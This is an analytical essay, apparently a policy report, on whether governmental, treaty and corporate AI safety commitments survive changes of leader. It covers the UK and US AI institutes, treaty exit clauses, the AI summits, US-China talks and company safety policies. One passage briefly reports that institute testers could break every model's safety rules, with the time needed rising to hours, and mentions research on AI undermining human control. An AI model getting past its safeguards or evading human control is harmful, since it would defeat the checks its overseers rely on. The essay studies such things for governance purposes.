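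The institute's lack of legal power became a problem in September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Later that month the White House asked developers to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that access returned after 17 days but that the institute can no longer count on it.

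The missing bill was supposed to close this gap, though it might not have settled the dispute. Britain could have banned the sale of untested models within its borders, but it couldn't have made an American company defy the US government. The White House can therefore block part of a British commitment, which a forecaster who looked only at British politics would have missed.

Kanishka Narayan, Burnham's AI minister, opened his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), by saying that Britain's early factory laws had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them until it created an inspectorate of four people in 1833. By contrast, British AI policy now has inspectors but no law. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In August he had said he would consider making tests compulsory if that seemed useful, according to ITPro's *Reports*.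 He didn't name a date or an event that would make the government act.

### What Burnham promised on 30 November 2026

Burnham did not take office as an advocate of AI safety. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times' view that AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him in July. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he later told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to give Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table.

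Two events in late November changed Burnham's priorities. A cyberattack forced Britain's welfare ministry to take services offline, and he said the attackers had used AI tools. On 29 November, UK AISI sent him a letter about how quickly companies were using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's conclusion that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". The next day Burnham set out his plans to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs.

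Staff whom Sunak had recruited under a Conservative government helped turn a Labour prime minister's attention to AI. This is perhaps the best argument for putting a commitment into an organisation rather than leaving it in a speech or a summit declaration, because the organisation's staff can make the case again to each new leader.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists Burnham's commitments. They include a push for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, but most concern Britain. The table shows what would probably happen to the main domestic commitments if his successor took no interest in them.

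| Commitment | If his successor takes no interest | What would help it last |
|---|---|---|
| A Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair | It stops meeting | A legal duty on ministers to report to Parliament every year |
| Another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences | The money runs out | A separate line for the institute in the next long-term spending plan |
| The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | It stays in force, if Parliament has passed it | Regulators with enough staff to enforce it |
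| A review of whether that bill's rules should cover government services | Ministers can shelve its findings | A deadline for ministers to respond |
| Independent evaluation of companies' models by the institute | It continues while companies cooperate | A legal right of access |

The cyber bill has the best prospects of the five and depends least on Burnham, since it dates from the 2024 King's Speech. It would require essential services, data centres and some technology suppliers to meet tougher security rules and report serious attacks within 24 hours. But it protects the targets of attacks, and wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

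The £500 million may give the institute less security than it seems to. It also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and Downing Street didn't say how much is for testing models. At £66 million a year, the £240 million from 2025 would last a little over three and a half years, roughly until the next general election, which is due by August 2029. A new government could then let the money run out without having to announce a cut.

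Burnham's list includes no law on frontier developers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced his own bill to ban superintelligent AI, but Mondaq gave it little chance without government support. The next King's Speech will be a good test of Burnham's intentions. The 2024 speech named the cyber bill but only mentioned legislation on AI models, and two years later only the cyber bill existed. A named bill with a published draft would be much better evidence than another statement of intent.

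A bill could also keep the forgotten promise of January 2025 and give the institute a basis in statute. Sunak could set it up within months because it needed no legislation, which also means a minister could now close it just as quickly without asking Parliament.

### What happened to the American institute

The American institute began in much the same way but later faced more difficulty. The Biden administration set it up after the president's October 2023 AI order, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency in the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute survived because it already had staff and work under way and NIST had other legal powers to run it.

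In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. NIST also uses "super intelligence" as the heading for its AI work in general, on its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which it revised on 30 September 2026.

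The institute still tests models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported in May that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests before and after release, including in classified settings. NIST also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. The institute is now officially industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI.

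It does this on about $10 million a year. The British budget of £66 million (about $88 million) is nearly nine times as large. The gap in testing capacity is probably smaller, because experts from other American agencies take part in the evaluations. But the institute can lose those experts when their own agencies need them back.

A body can continue to exist without visibly doing much. NIST created a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations alongside the institute, and it grew from about 200 members to about 280. The consortium never formally ended, but FedScoop could find no public record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, so an outsider can't tell whether it did anything for two years. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name too and announced six working groups.

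### Whether a renamed body counts as a surviving commitment

Neither institute has ended by Lewis's definition, because a new name alone doesn't count as a termination. That definition suits a study of organisations, but it can miss the end of a safety commitment, which is a promise to do something about a risk. An institute could keep its building, staff and budget but stop doing what the founder promised, and Lewis would still count it as surviving.

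It is more useful to list the body's original tasks and check whether each one continued. In Britain, tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks continued after the renaming. Research on loss of control also continued, though critics of the new name might have expected it to end. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, he also warned Parliament of risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

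The institute's later output supports him. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests from before and after the institute changed its name. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, although they could still break every system they tested.

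The founding paper included effects on society in the institute's work, but the 2025 announcement excluded bias. People who supported the institute mainly for its work on catastrophic risks can reasonably say that the commitment survived, but those who supported it out of concern about discrimination can just as reasonably say that the government replaced the commitment with a narrower one.

The American case is harder to judge. The institute still runs tests, but it now serves an administration that wants American AI to spread quickly, and the test results alone won't show how that affects its choices. A better sign is whether it ever publishes a finding that embarrasses an American company, or ever delays a release. If it only reports problems with foreign models, it has abandoned a large part of its purpose, even if its methods haven't changed.

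A new name can also help a body survive. A minister gets little credit for continuing a predecessor's project but can claim it as his own if he relaunches it. Kyle presented the new title as "the logical next step", and Trump's officials could hardly have kept a Biden institute with "safety" in its name while campaigning against AI safety rules. But each new description changes which projects staff can easily defend. After two or three relaunches, the original purpose may be gone, even if nobody set out to remove it.

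### How to protect an agency from its leaders

Legislators who expect a hostile successor can make an agency harder to control, which political scientists call insulation. Several methods are common, and each has a weakness.

| Method | What it prevents | What a hostile leader can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Founding by statute | Abolishing the agency by a minister's or president's decision | Leave posts empty or ignore its work |
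| A fixed term for the head | Automatic replacement after an election | Wait for the term to end, or dismiss the head early if the law allows it |
| Protection from dismissal | Firing the head over a policy disagreement | Look for misconduct, or challenge the protection in court |
| Independent funding | Cutting the agency's money in the yearly budget | Appoint a head who doesn't spend it |

The methods work best together. Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau independent funding and protected its director from dismissal. But in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court ruled that the president could fire the director at will, so in 2025 Trump could install a head who halted most of the bureau's work.

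Lewis found in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) that Congress is more likely to insulate an agency when its majority disagrees with the president. Presidents resist this, and they can avoid the dispute by creating agencies themselves. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), he and William Howell compared 425 American agencies set up between 1946 and 1995, and found that those created by presidents and their officials were much less insulated than those Congress created by statute. The American AI institute, which the executive branch created, also has little insulation.

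Insulation seems to help agencies last, as Lewis found in a 2004 article that insulated agencies were more durable than others. If an institute without a statute had a 5% chance of ending each year, and a statute halved that risk, as in his earlier study, its chance of lasting ten years would rise from 60% to 78%. The true effect may be smaller, because his findings are only associations and his data end in the 1990s, when American law still allowed a kind of protection that the Supreme Court has since largely removed.

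Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official economic forecasts. Parliament founded it by statute in 2011, and the Treasury can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a committee of MPs. These protections didn't stop the government from announcing large tax cuts in September 2022 without publishing a forecast from the office. Investors sold British government bonds, and ministers soon abandoned most of the cuts. In 2024 Parliament changed the law so that the office must assess such large measures even if ministers don't ask it to.

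An AI institute could have the same weakness. Protecting its director would do little good if ministers or developers could fail to send it a model. A legal right to receive every frontier model before release, even if no minister asks for a test, would protect the testing.

### American law on dismissal after Trump v. Slaughter

For most of the last century, Congress could stop a president from firing the members of some agencies over policy. The Federal Trade Commission was the standard example. Its 1914 founding law provides for five commissioners with seven-year terms and lets the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was largely similar to that of a court or a legislature.

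In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The only reason he gave in his letters was that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", and he didn't accuse them of misconduct. They sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), Congress may still be able to protect an agency's leaders from dismissal if the agency "exercises no part of the executive power". Otherwise the president may dismiss them. CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that more than two dozen multi-member agencies have similar protections, and that the Court treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, differently.

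The ruling limits how independent an American AI regulator could be. A commission that could block a model's release or fine a developer would clearly use executive power, so Congress couldn't protect its members from a president who disagreed with them. A body that only tested models and reported the results to Congress would have a better argument for protection, but no court has yet decided such a case. Congress may therefore be able to protect an AI agency only if it gives the agency very little power.

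Congress can still protect the institute in other ways. It can establish the institute by statute, so that a president can't lawfully abolish it alone, and fund it for several years at a time. It can also require the institute to publish every result by a fixed date, which would make interference easier to notice. States are freer to protect their own officials, because the ruling concerns the president's powers under the federal constitution. The ruling doesn't apply in Britain, where Parliament could give the head of UK AISI the same protection as the chair of the budget office.

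### Who should control an agency that ministers can't dismiss

The main objection to insulation is democratic. If voters elect a government that promises faster AI development, they can fairly expect it to change the policy, and an official whom ministers can't remove may block the change. The Court's majority in *Slaughter* similarly held that a president "may remove his subordinates at will". The objection also applies to expert bodies, because expertise doesn't determine how much risk a country should accept in return for cheaper medicine or higher wages. Sánchez-Cuenca's doubts about rules that protect a policy from later democratic decisions also apply.

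Defenders of insulation reply that an elected legislature creates these agencies and can change or abolish them. A new government with a majority can do this by passing a law after a public debate. Insulation only stops it from getting the same result quietly by firing one person. This reply is stronger in Britain, where statutes are easier to change, than in the United States, where the filibuster could block the abolition of an unpopular agency for decades.

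The reply is also stronger for an agency that measures risks than for one that makes the final decision. Suppose the institute's director has a protected seven-year term and must publish a test report on every frontier model, but ministers decide whether the model goes on sale. Voters keep control of the decision and get information that a government might prefer to hide. Kyle made this distinction when he said that the institute's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be". The distinction isn't perfectly clean, since a director who chooses which dangers to test for also influences what ministers worry about.

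Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that politicians who fear their opponents will one day run an agency often constrain it with detailed rules, which make it worse at its job. A British statute that listed each test used in 2026 would protect those tests from a hostile minister, but it would also require staff to keep running them in 2032, when the dangers may be different. Parliament could instead write the duty to test and the director's independence into law, and let the institute choose the tests.

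Direct control by ministers doesn't guarantee accountability either. In July 2026 the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet UK AISI, which has no statutory independence. The committee's chair wrote to the institute's director on 7 September to complain that the request was still unconfirmed after almost two months. A statute that protected the director could also require him to appear before MPs on fixed dates.

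## Judging commitments between states

National laws and protected directors bind only one country, and its legislature can later undo them without consulting other governments. Under a treaty, other governments have made promises in return and may object if one of them withdraws. How much longer a treaty makes a commitment last depends largely on how easily members can leave and whether the others can detect cheating.

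### How states join treaties and leave them

A government's signature usually isn't enough to bind its country to a major treaty. The country must also ratify (formally accept) the treaty, often after a vote in the legislature. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must consent, so a treaty that passes normally has support in both parties. That support is a good sign that the treaty will last, whatever its legal force. But presidents also accept many international agreements without asking the Senate, and these start without such support.

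Veto players whose consent is needed to join a treaty may have no say in leaving it. The US Constitution doesn't specify who can end a treaty, and presidents have done it alone, as George W. Bush did when he withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2023 Congress passed a law that bars the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress, but no court has ruled on it.

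Most treaties contain a clause on how to leave. Helfer (2005) wrote in *Exiting Treaties* that scholars had largely ignored these clauses, even though states had used them roughly 1,500 times since 1945 to leave multilateral treaties. A typical clause requires written notice and a wait of three months to a year. Some clauses also forbid giving notice in the first few years, or require the state to give reasons.

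Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the presumption is that members can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause. In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has none. The United Nations replied that it could leave only if every other member agreed, and still lists North Korea as a member.

Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005) summarises Helfer's case that lawful exit sometimes helps the treaty system, partly because states will promise more if they know they can leave. Suppose a country has an 80% chance of gaining 3 from a treaty on testing AI models and a 20% chance of losing 20 if it stays in. Without an exit, the expected value is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.6, so the country doesn't join. If it can leave after a year's notice and limit the loss to 5, the expected value is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5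 = 1.4, so it joins. The country would prefer to be able to leave without notice, but then the other members could no longer rely on its promise.

A state that lawfully withdraws from a treaty can still damage its relations with the other members, though not its reputation everywhere. Using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, the political scientist Averell Schmidt found that the other members ratify fewer agreements with a state that withdraws. A leader thinking of leaving an AI treaty would therefore have more to lose if he wants trade or defence agreements with other members, and little to lose if he wants no new agreements.

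### Whether new leaders keep old alliances

The best statistical evidence on treaties and changes of leader comes from military alliances. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 1989 to see whether a state became more likely to break its alliance after a new leader took power with a different support base, meaning the groups in society that keep a leader in office.

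A new leader doesn't always bring a new support base. When John Major replaced Margaret Thatcher as British prime minister in 1990, the governing party stayed the same and so did most of its supporters. When Ayatollah Khomeini replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979, the groups behind the government changed too. The researchers recorded which leadership changes brought in a different support base, and compared the risk of a broken alliance with and without such a change. They counted an alliance as broken only if a member ended it in violation of its terms, so leaving with proper notice didn't count.

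In non-democracies, alliances were more likely to be broken when a new leader relied on a different support base. No such effect appeared in democracies, although power often passes between groups there. One explanation is that democratic leaders compete for some of the same voters and need other institutions to agree to big changes. Another is that democracies are more careful about which alliances they sign, in which case their institutions explain less of the difference.

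The result is only partly encouraging for treaties among democracies. A state has strong reasons to keep an ally that may defend it, but most safety agreements offer no such direct incentive. More importantly, a democracy that lawfully withdraws from a treaty has kept its word by this measure. Someone who wants to know whether a safety commitment will last cares about lawful withdrawals as well as violations.

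### The ban on biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defence. He could do this without anyone else's approval, and a successor could have reversed it the same way. His advisers had concluded that the weapons added little for a country with nuclear arms, and over the next few years the military destroyed its stockpile and turned part of its main laboratory over to cancer research. By the time Nixon resigned in 1974, a new president who wanted the weapons back would have had to rebuild the programme almost from nothing.

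The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. They can leave on three months' notice, but none of the nearly 190 members has. In 1990 Congress also made it a federal crime to develop or possess these weapons. No later American government has tried to reverse the ban.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. From about 1973 it built up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence, and President Yeltsin admitted the breach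 in 1992.

The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Even weak inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme. If they had an independent 10% chance of finding it each year, the chance of missing it for the 19 years from 1973 to 1992 would have been 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a state that expects inspectors hides things better, and the equipment that grows anthrax can also make vaccines. The Bush administration made similar arguments in 2001, when it rejected a draft agreement on inspections. It also feared that inspectors would expose commercial and military secrets.

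What happened to Nixon's own order shows that this problem isn't limited to dictatorships. In 1975 a Senate committee discovered that someone at the CIA had kept a small store of shellfish toxin that the order required the agency to destroy. The amount was tiny compared with the Soviet programme, but the committee found it only because it was investigating the agency. Someone who checked only the treaty's membership list each year from 1975 would have concluded that the ban was working well. A long membership list would be similarly weak evidence that an AI agreement was working, because a data centre looks much the same whatever model it is training.

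### The Paris agreement and the American presidency

Under the Paris climate agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and reports its progress. President Obama brought the United States into the agreement in 2016 without seeking Senate approval, which he would not have won. The negotiators knew that the next president might want to leave, and under the exit clause members cannot give notice until three years after the agreement took effect and must then wait another year to leave.

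| | First American exit | Second American exit |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump announces it | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Formal notice | 4 November 2019, the first day possible | 27 January 2025 |
| Exit takes effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Time outside | 107 days, until Biden's return took effect | About three years at least, unless Trump changes his mind |

The clause worked well against the first withdrawal, which took effect the day after the election that Trump lost. But a waiting period that runs from the agreement's start protects it only once, and by 2025 the three years were long over. Restarting the wait when a country rejoined wouldn't have stopped Trump from giving notice in 2025 either, because the US rejoined in February 2021 and its three years would have ended in February 2024. A longer notice period would have helped more.

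Formal membership also mattered less than these dates suggest. Trump's officials began to dismantle federal climate rules in 2017, while the United States was still a member of the Paris Agreement. They could do this because the agreement doesn't force a country to meet the target it has set. The delay before withdrawal took effect left a successor an easy way to return, but it didn't keep the climate policy in place.

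Rejoining the Paris agreement may now be harder. In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would also leave the 1992 climate convention, and only members of the convention can belong to the Paris agreement. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, but lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rely on that vote to rejoin the convention or would again need the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

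### New START and a treaty with an end date

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. It took effect in February 2011 and narrowly outlasted Trump's first term. It was due to end on 5 February 2021, and Biden and Putin extended it two days before then. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years.

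Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but said Russia would respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments signed nothing, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Kang describes New START in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* as the last nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow.

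No treaty has replaced New START. Trump, Putin and China's President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since it expired. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply. Trump wants China in any new treaty, but China wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it accepts any limits. China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have over 5,000 each.

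New START had an end date, so it could end without either country withdrawing, whereas the biological weapons ban continues unless its members act. Accepting an end date can be reasonable if there would be no treaty without one. But it lets whoever is in office when the treaty expires decide whether to renew it, and the treaty's supporters need a deal ready by then.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to Delhi

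Governments have made most of their joint promises on AI safety in summit declarations rather than treaties. They don't ratify these declarations and can ignore them without giving notice.

| Summit | What governments declared | Who didn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and they would study the risks together | Both the United States and China signed |
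| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers would work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit | China attended but didn't sign the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be inclusive and sustainable | The United States and Britain |
| Delhi, February 2026 | AI should be widely available, "secure, trustworthy and robust" | The United States and China both signed |

The Bletchley declaration had 29 signatories, counting the European Union. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) calls it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. Just over two years later, nearly three times as many signed in Delhi, more than 80 countries, but they made no concrete safety commitments, only voluntary ones on a broad range of subjects. More governments could accept the text as its demands about dangerous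 models weakened.

Governments dropped the follow-up from the Seoul summit within nine months. In Paris, they reached no agreement on the thresholds for severe risk. Companies had also promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, but the French hosts left any check on this out of the programme, according to RUSI's commentary *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet. The hosts also sidelined the 100 scientists who had written a report on AI risks for the summit. No one broke a rule, because each host sets the agenda for its own summit.

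A refusal to sign can be hard to interpret. The British government said the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Campos and Touzet thought this could mean that Britain was defending what it had started at Bletchley. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, treats the refusal as part of a turn away from safety to align with the new American administration. Britain's later conduct gives some support to both interpretations, since the government kept testing for dangerous capabilities but narrowed the institute's work.

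Two projects from the first summits continued after the hosts' interest faded. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley to review the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how to manage the risks. About 100 experts wrote the first full edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from 30 countries. It came out just before the Paris summit, and a second edition came out just before the Delhi summit. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, which was still published.

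The other is the network of government AI institutes, which began in 2024. According to Rachovitsa, the United States and Britain proposed to rename it and the other members refused. During the dispute, the head of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". After the refusal, the United States stayed out of the second and third rounds of joint testing, while Britain helped to lead them. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name but kept the network running, with Britain as coordinator.

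The report and the network both had staff, a chair or coordinator, and planned work that didn't depend on the summit's host. The thresholds had only a deadline. Governments can take part in both surviving projects without restricting their companies, so the projects' survival is weak evidence of whether a stricter joint promise would last.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026 Xi made a state visit to Washington, and he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which use different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

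Under Biden, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. They never held a second round, and neither side announced that the talks were over. In November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that two years later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented a broader understanding as a major achievement. Bessent said it meant that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

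The new dialogue has already gone further than the old one, at least in planning. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September round and that the governments set the next for 27 November. The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This gives it senior officials and regular meetings but also exposes it to trade disputes, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A separate dialogue run by the two foreign ministries or AI institutes would probably be duller but safer from such disputes.

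The dialogue also depends on Trump and Xi themselves. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029. Xi faces no election, and the alliance study suggests that a Chinese commitment is most at risk if a successor brings different groups to power. That may not happen for many years, but the date is much harder to predict than the end of Trump's term.

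EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, since it can't pass on a warning it never received. He says the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold, assign technical staff, and protect sensitive information. Congress hasn't yet passed a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

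Older channels show why the staffing matters. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and it survived every change of leadership during the Cold War. Operators at each end sent test messages every hour, so they would have noticed a failure quickly. China, by contrast, suspended several military channels with the United States in August 2022 after a senior American politician visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until late 2023. China's defence minister also declined a call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If either side can close a channel to show displeasure, it may be unavailable when an AI agent from one country breaks into a hospital's computers in the other.

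Routine test messages and a rule that the channel stays open during disputes would therefore help the channel more than another friendly meeting. A full treaty isn't on offer. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The proposed Manchester Compact

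Britain will chair the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to sign the Manchester Compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports. He proposes four guardrails: humans should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public. 10 Downing Street has promised that UK AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

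Burnham needs to stay in office for 16 months to host the summit, and four of the last five prime ministers lasted that long. Getting the signatures may be harder. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block the compact. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press (2026). In November he told NBC that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. Burnham could probably get Trump's signature by making the text vague enough to fit both views, but then a later leader could abandon the compact without visibly breaking it.

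The second guardrail shows how wording affects whether a commitment can be checked. Governments could easily sign "Developers should be open about incidents", but no one could check whether they had kept to it. If they signed "Each member will require developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, by law, before the end of 2028", the other members could check at the deadline whether each country had passed the law. Once a country had done so, its next leader would have to repeal the law to drop the commitment, rather than just letting it lapse.

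Burnham has chosen a promising model. In his September speech to the United Nations, he cited the small working groups that the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). At their April 2009 summit, the G20's leaders also created the Financial Stability Board, which has a permanent staff in Switzerland and reviews whether members carry out agreed rules. The board still operates, although Gordon Brown, who hosted the summit, lost office 13 months later. But it can't force countries to comply, and members have carried out the rules unevenly.

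The G20 has no permanent staff, and its chair changes every year. If Burnham leaves the compact to the next host, it could lapse as the Seoul thresholds did. It helps that South Korea, which is due to chair in 2028, already has its own AI institute. The leaders could ask the network of institutes to report on each member's progress at that summit and every year afterwards. The network already exists, so a new British prime minister wouldn't have to set anything up, and the first report would be due even if Burnham had left office.

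## Judging a company's own safety policy

A company can replace its own safety policy by publishing a new version, usually without anyone outside having to agree, whereas a government that leaves a treaty normally has to give notice. Twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. All twelve policies had provisions for updating them, but only nine set conditions for halting the release of a model, and only eight for halting its development.

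### Who can change a policy, and why they do

Management usually writes the policy and decides whether the company has followed it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of the directors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decisions on safeguards, although the board can reverse them. Giving several people the power to block a change protects a rule only if they want different things, and a chief executive and a board often want the same thing.

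A change of leader or owner, pressure from rivals, or the need for revenue can weaken a company's safety policy. When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly got a promise that Google would keep their technology out of military work. DeepMind then spent years asking Google for more legal independence, and gave up in 2021.

Google later made a similar promise to the public. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles that listed things Google would not build, including weapons, and surveillance tools that violated international norms.

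On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI principles without its 2018 list of uses it would not pursue. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika said there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead AI development. Google reversed its pledge without changing leaders, since Sundar Pichai ran the company throughout. But the pledge's defenders had become weaker. In April 2024 Google had fired about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with Israel.

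Under its 2018 principles, Google couldn't build software that chooses targets for a missile. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law, and whether it may build such software depends on how it interprets its own text.

### What became of OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. This problem is part of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The company promised to use 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on the problem over four years.

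The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The promise lapsed without OpenAI formally withdrawing it. Sam Altman was still chief executive, but the two people with the strongest reason to ask for the promised computing power had left. The four-year period doesn't end until July 2027, and the company could still claim that other alignment work counts towards the total.

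The wording also made the promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 20% of what it had in July 2023 would be less than 1% of what it had three years later. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept even this smaller promise, because the company didn't publish its total computing power or commit to reporting how much the team received.

### How to compare two versions

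A company's change log is a useful place to start, but it can leave out the most important change. Anthropic's log describes version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate post for details. A reader has to compare the old and new texts to find out what happened to the pledge to pause.

It helps to note what triggers each clause, what the company must then do, what exceptions the clause allows, and who decides whether it applies. The verb also matters, because a company that writes "aim to" instead of "will" has not made a promise. The table breaks down Anthropic's pledge in this way.

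| Part of the clause | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model's abilities outgrow the company's safeguards | A "highly capable" model, plus certain facts about rivals |
| Duty | Pause until the safeguards are adequate | Delay development and release "as needed" |
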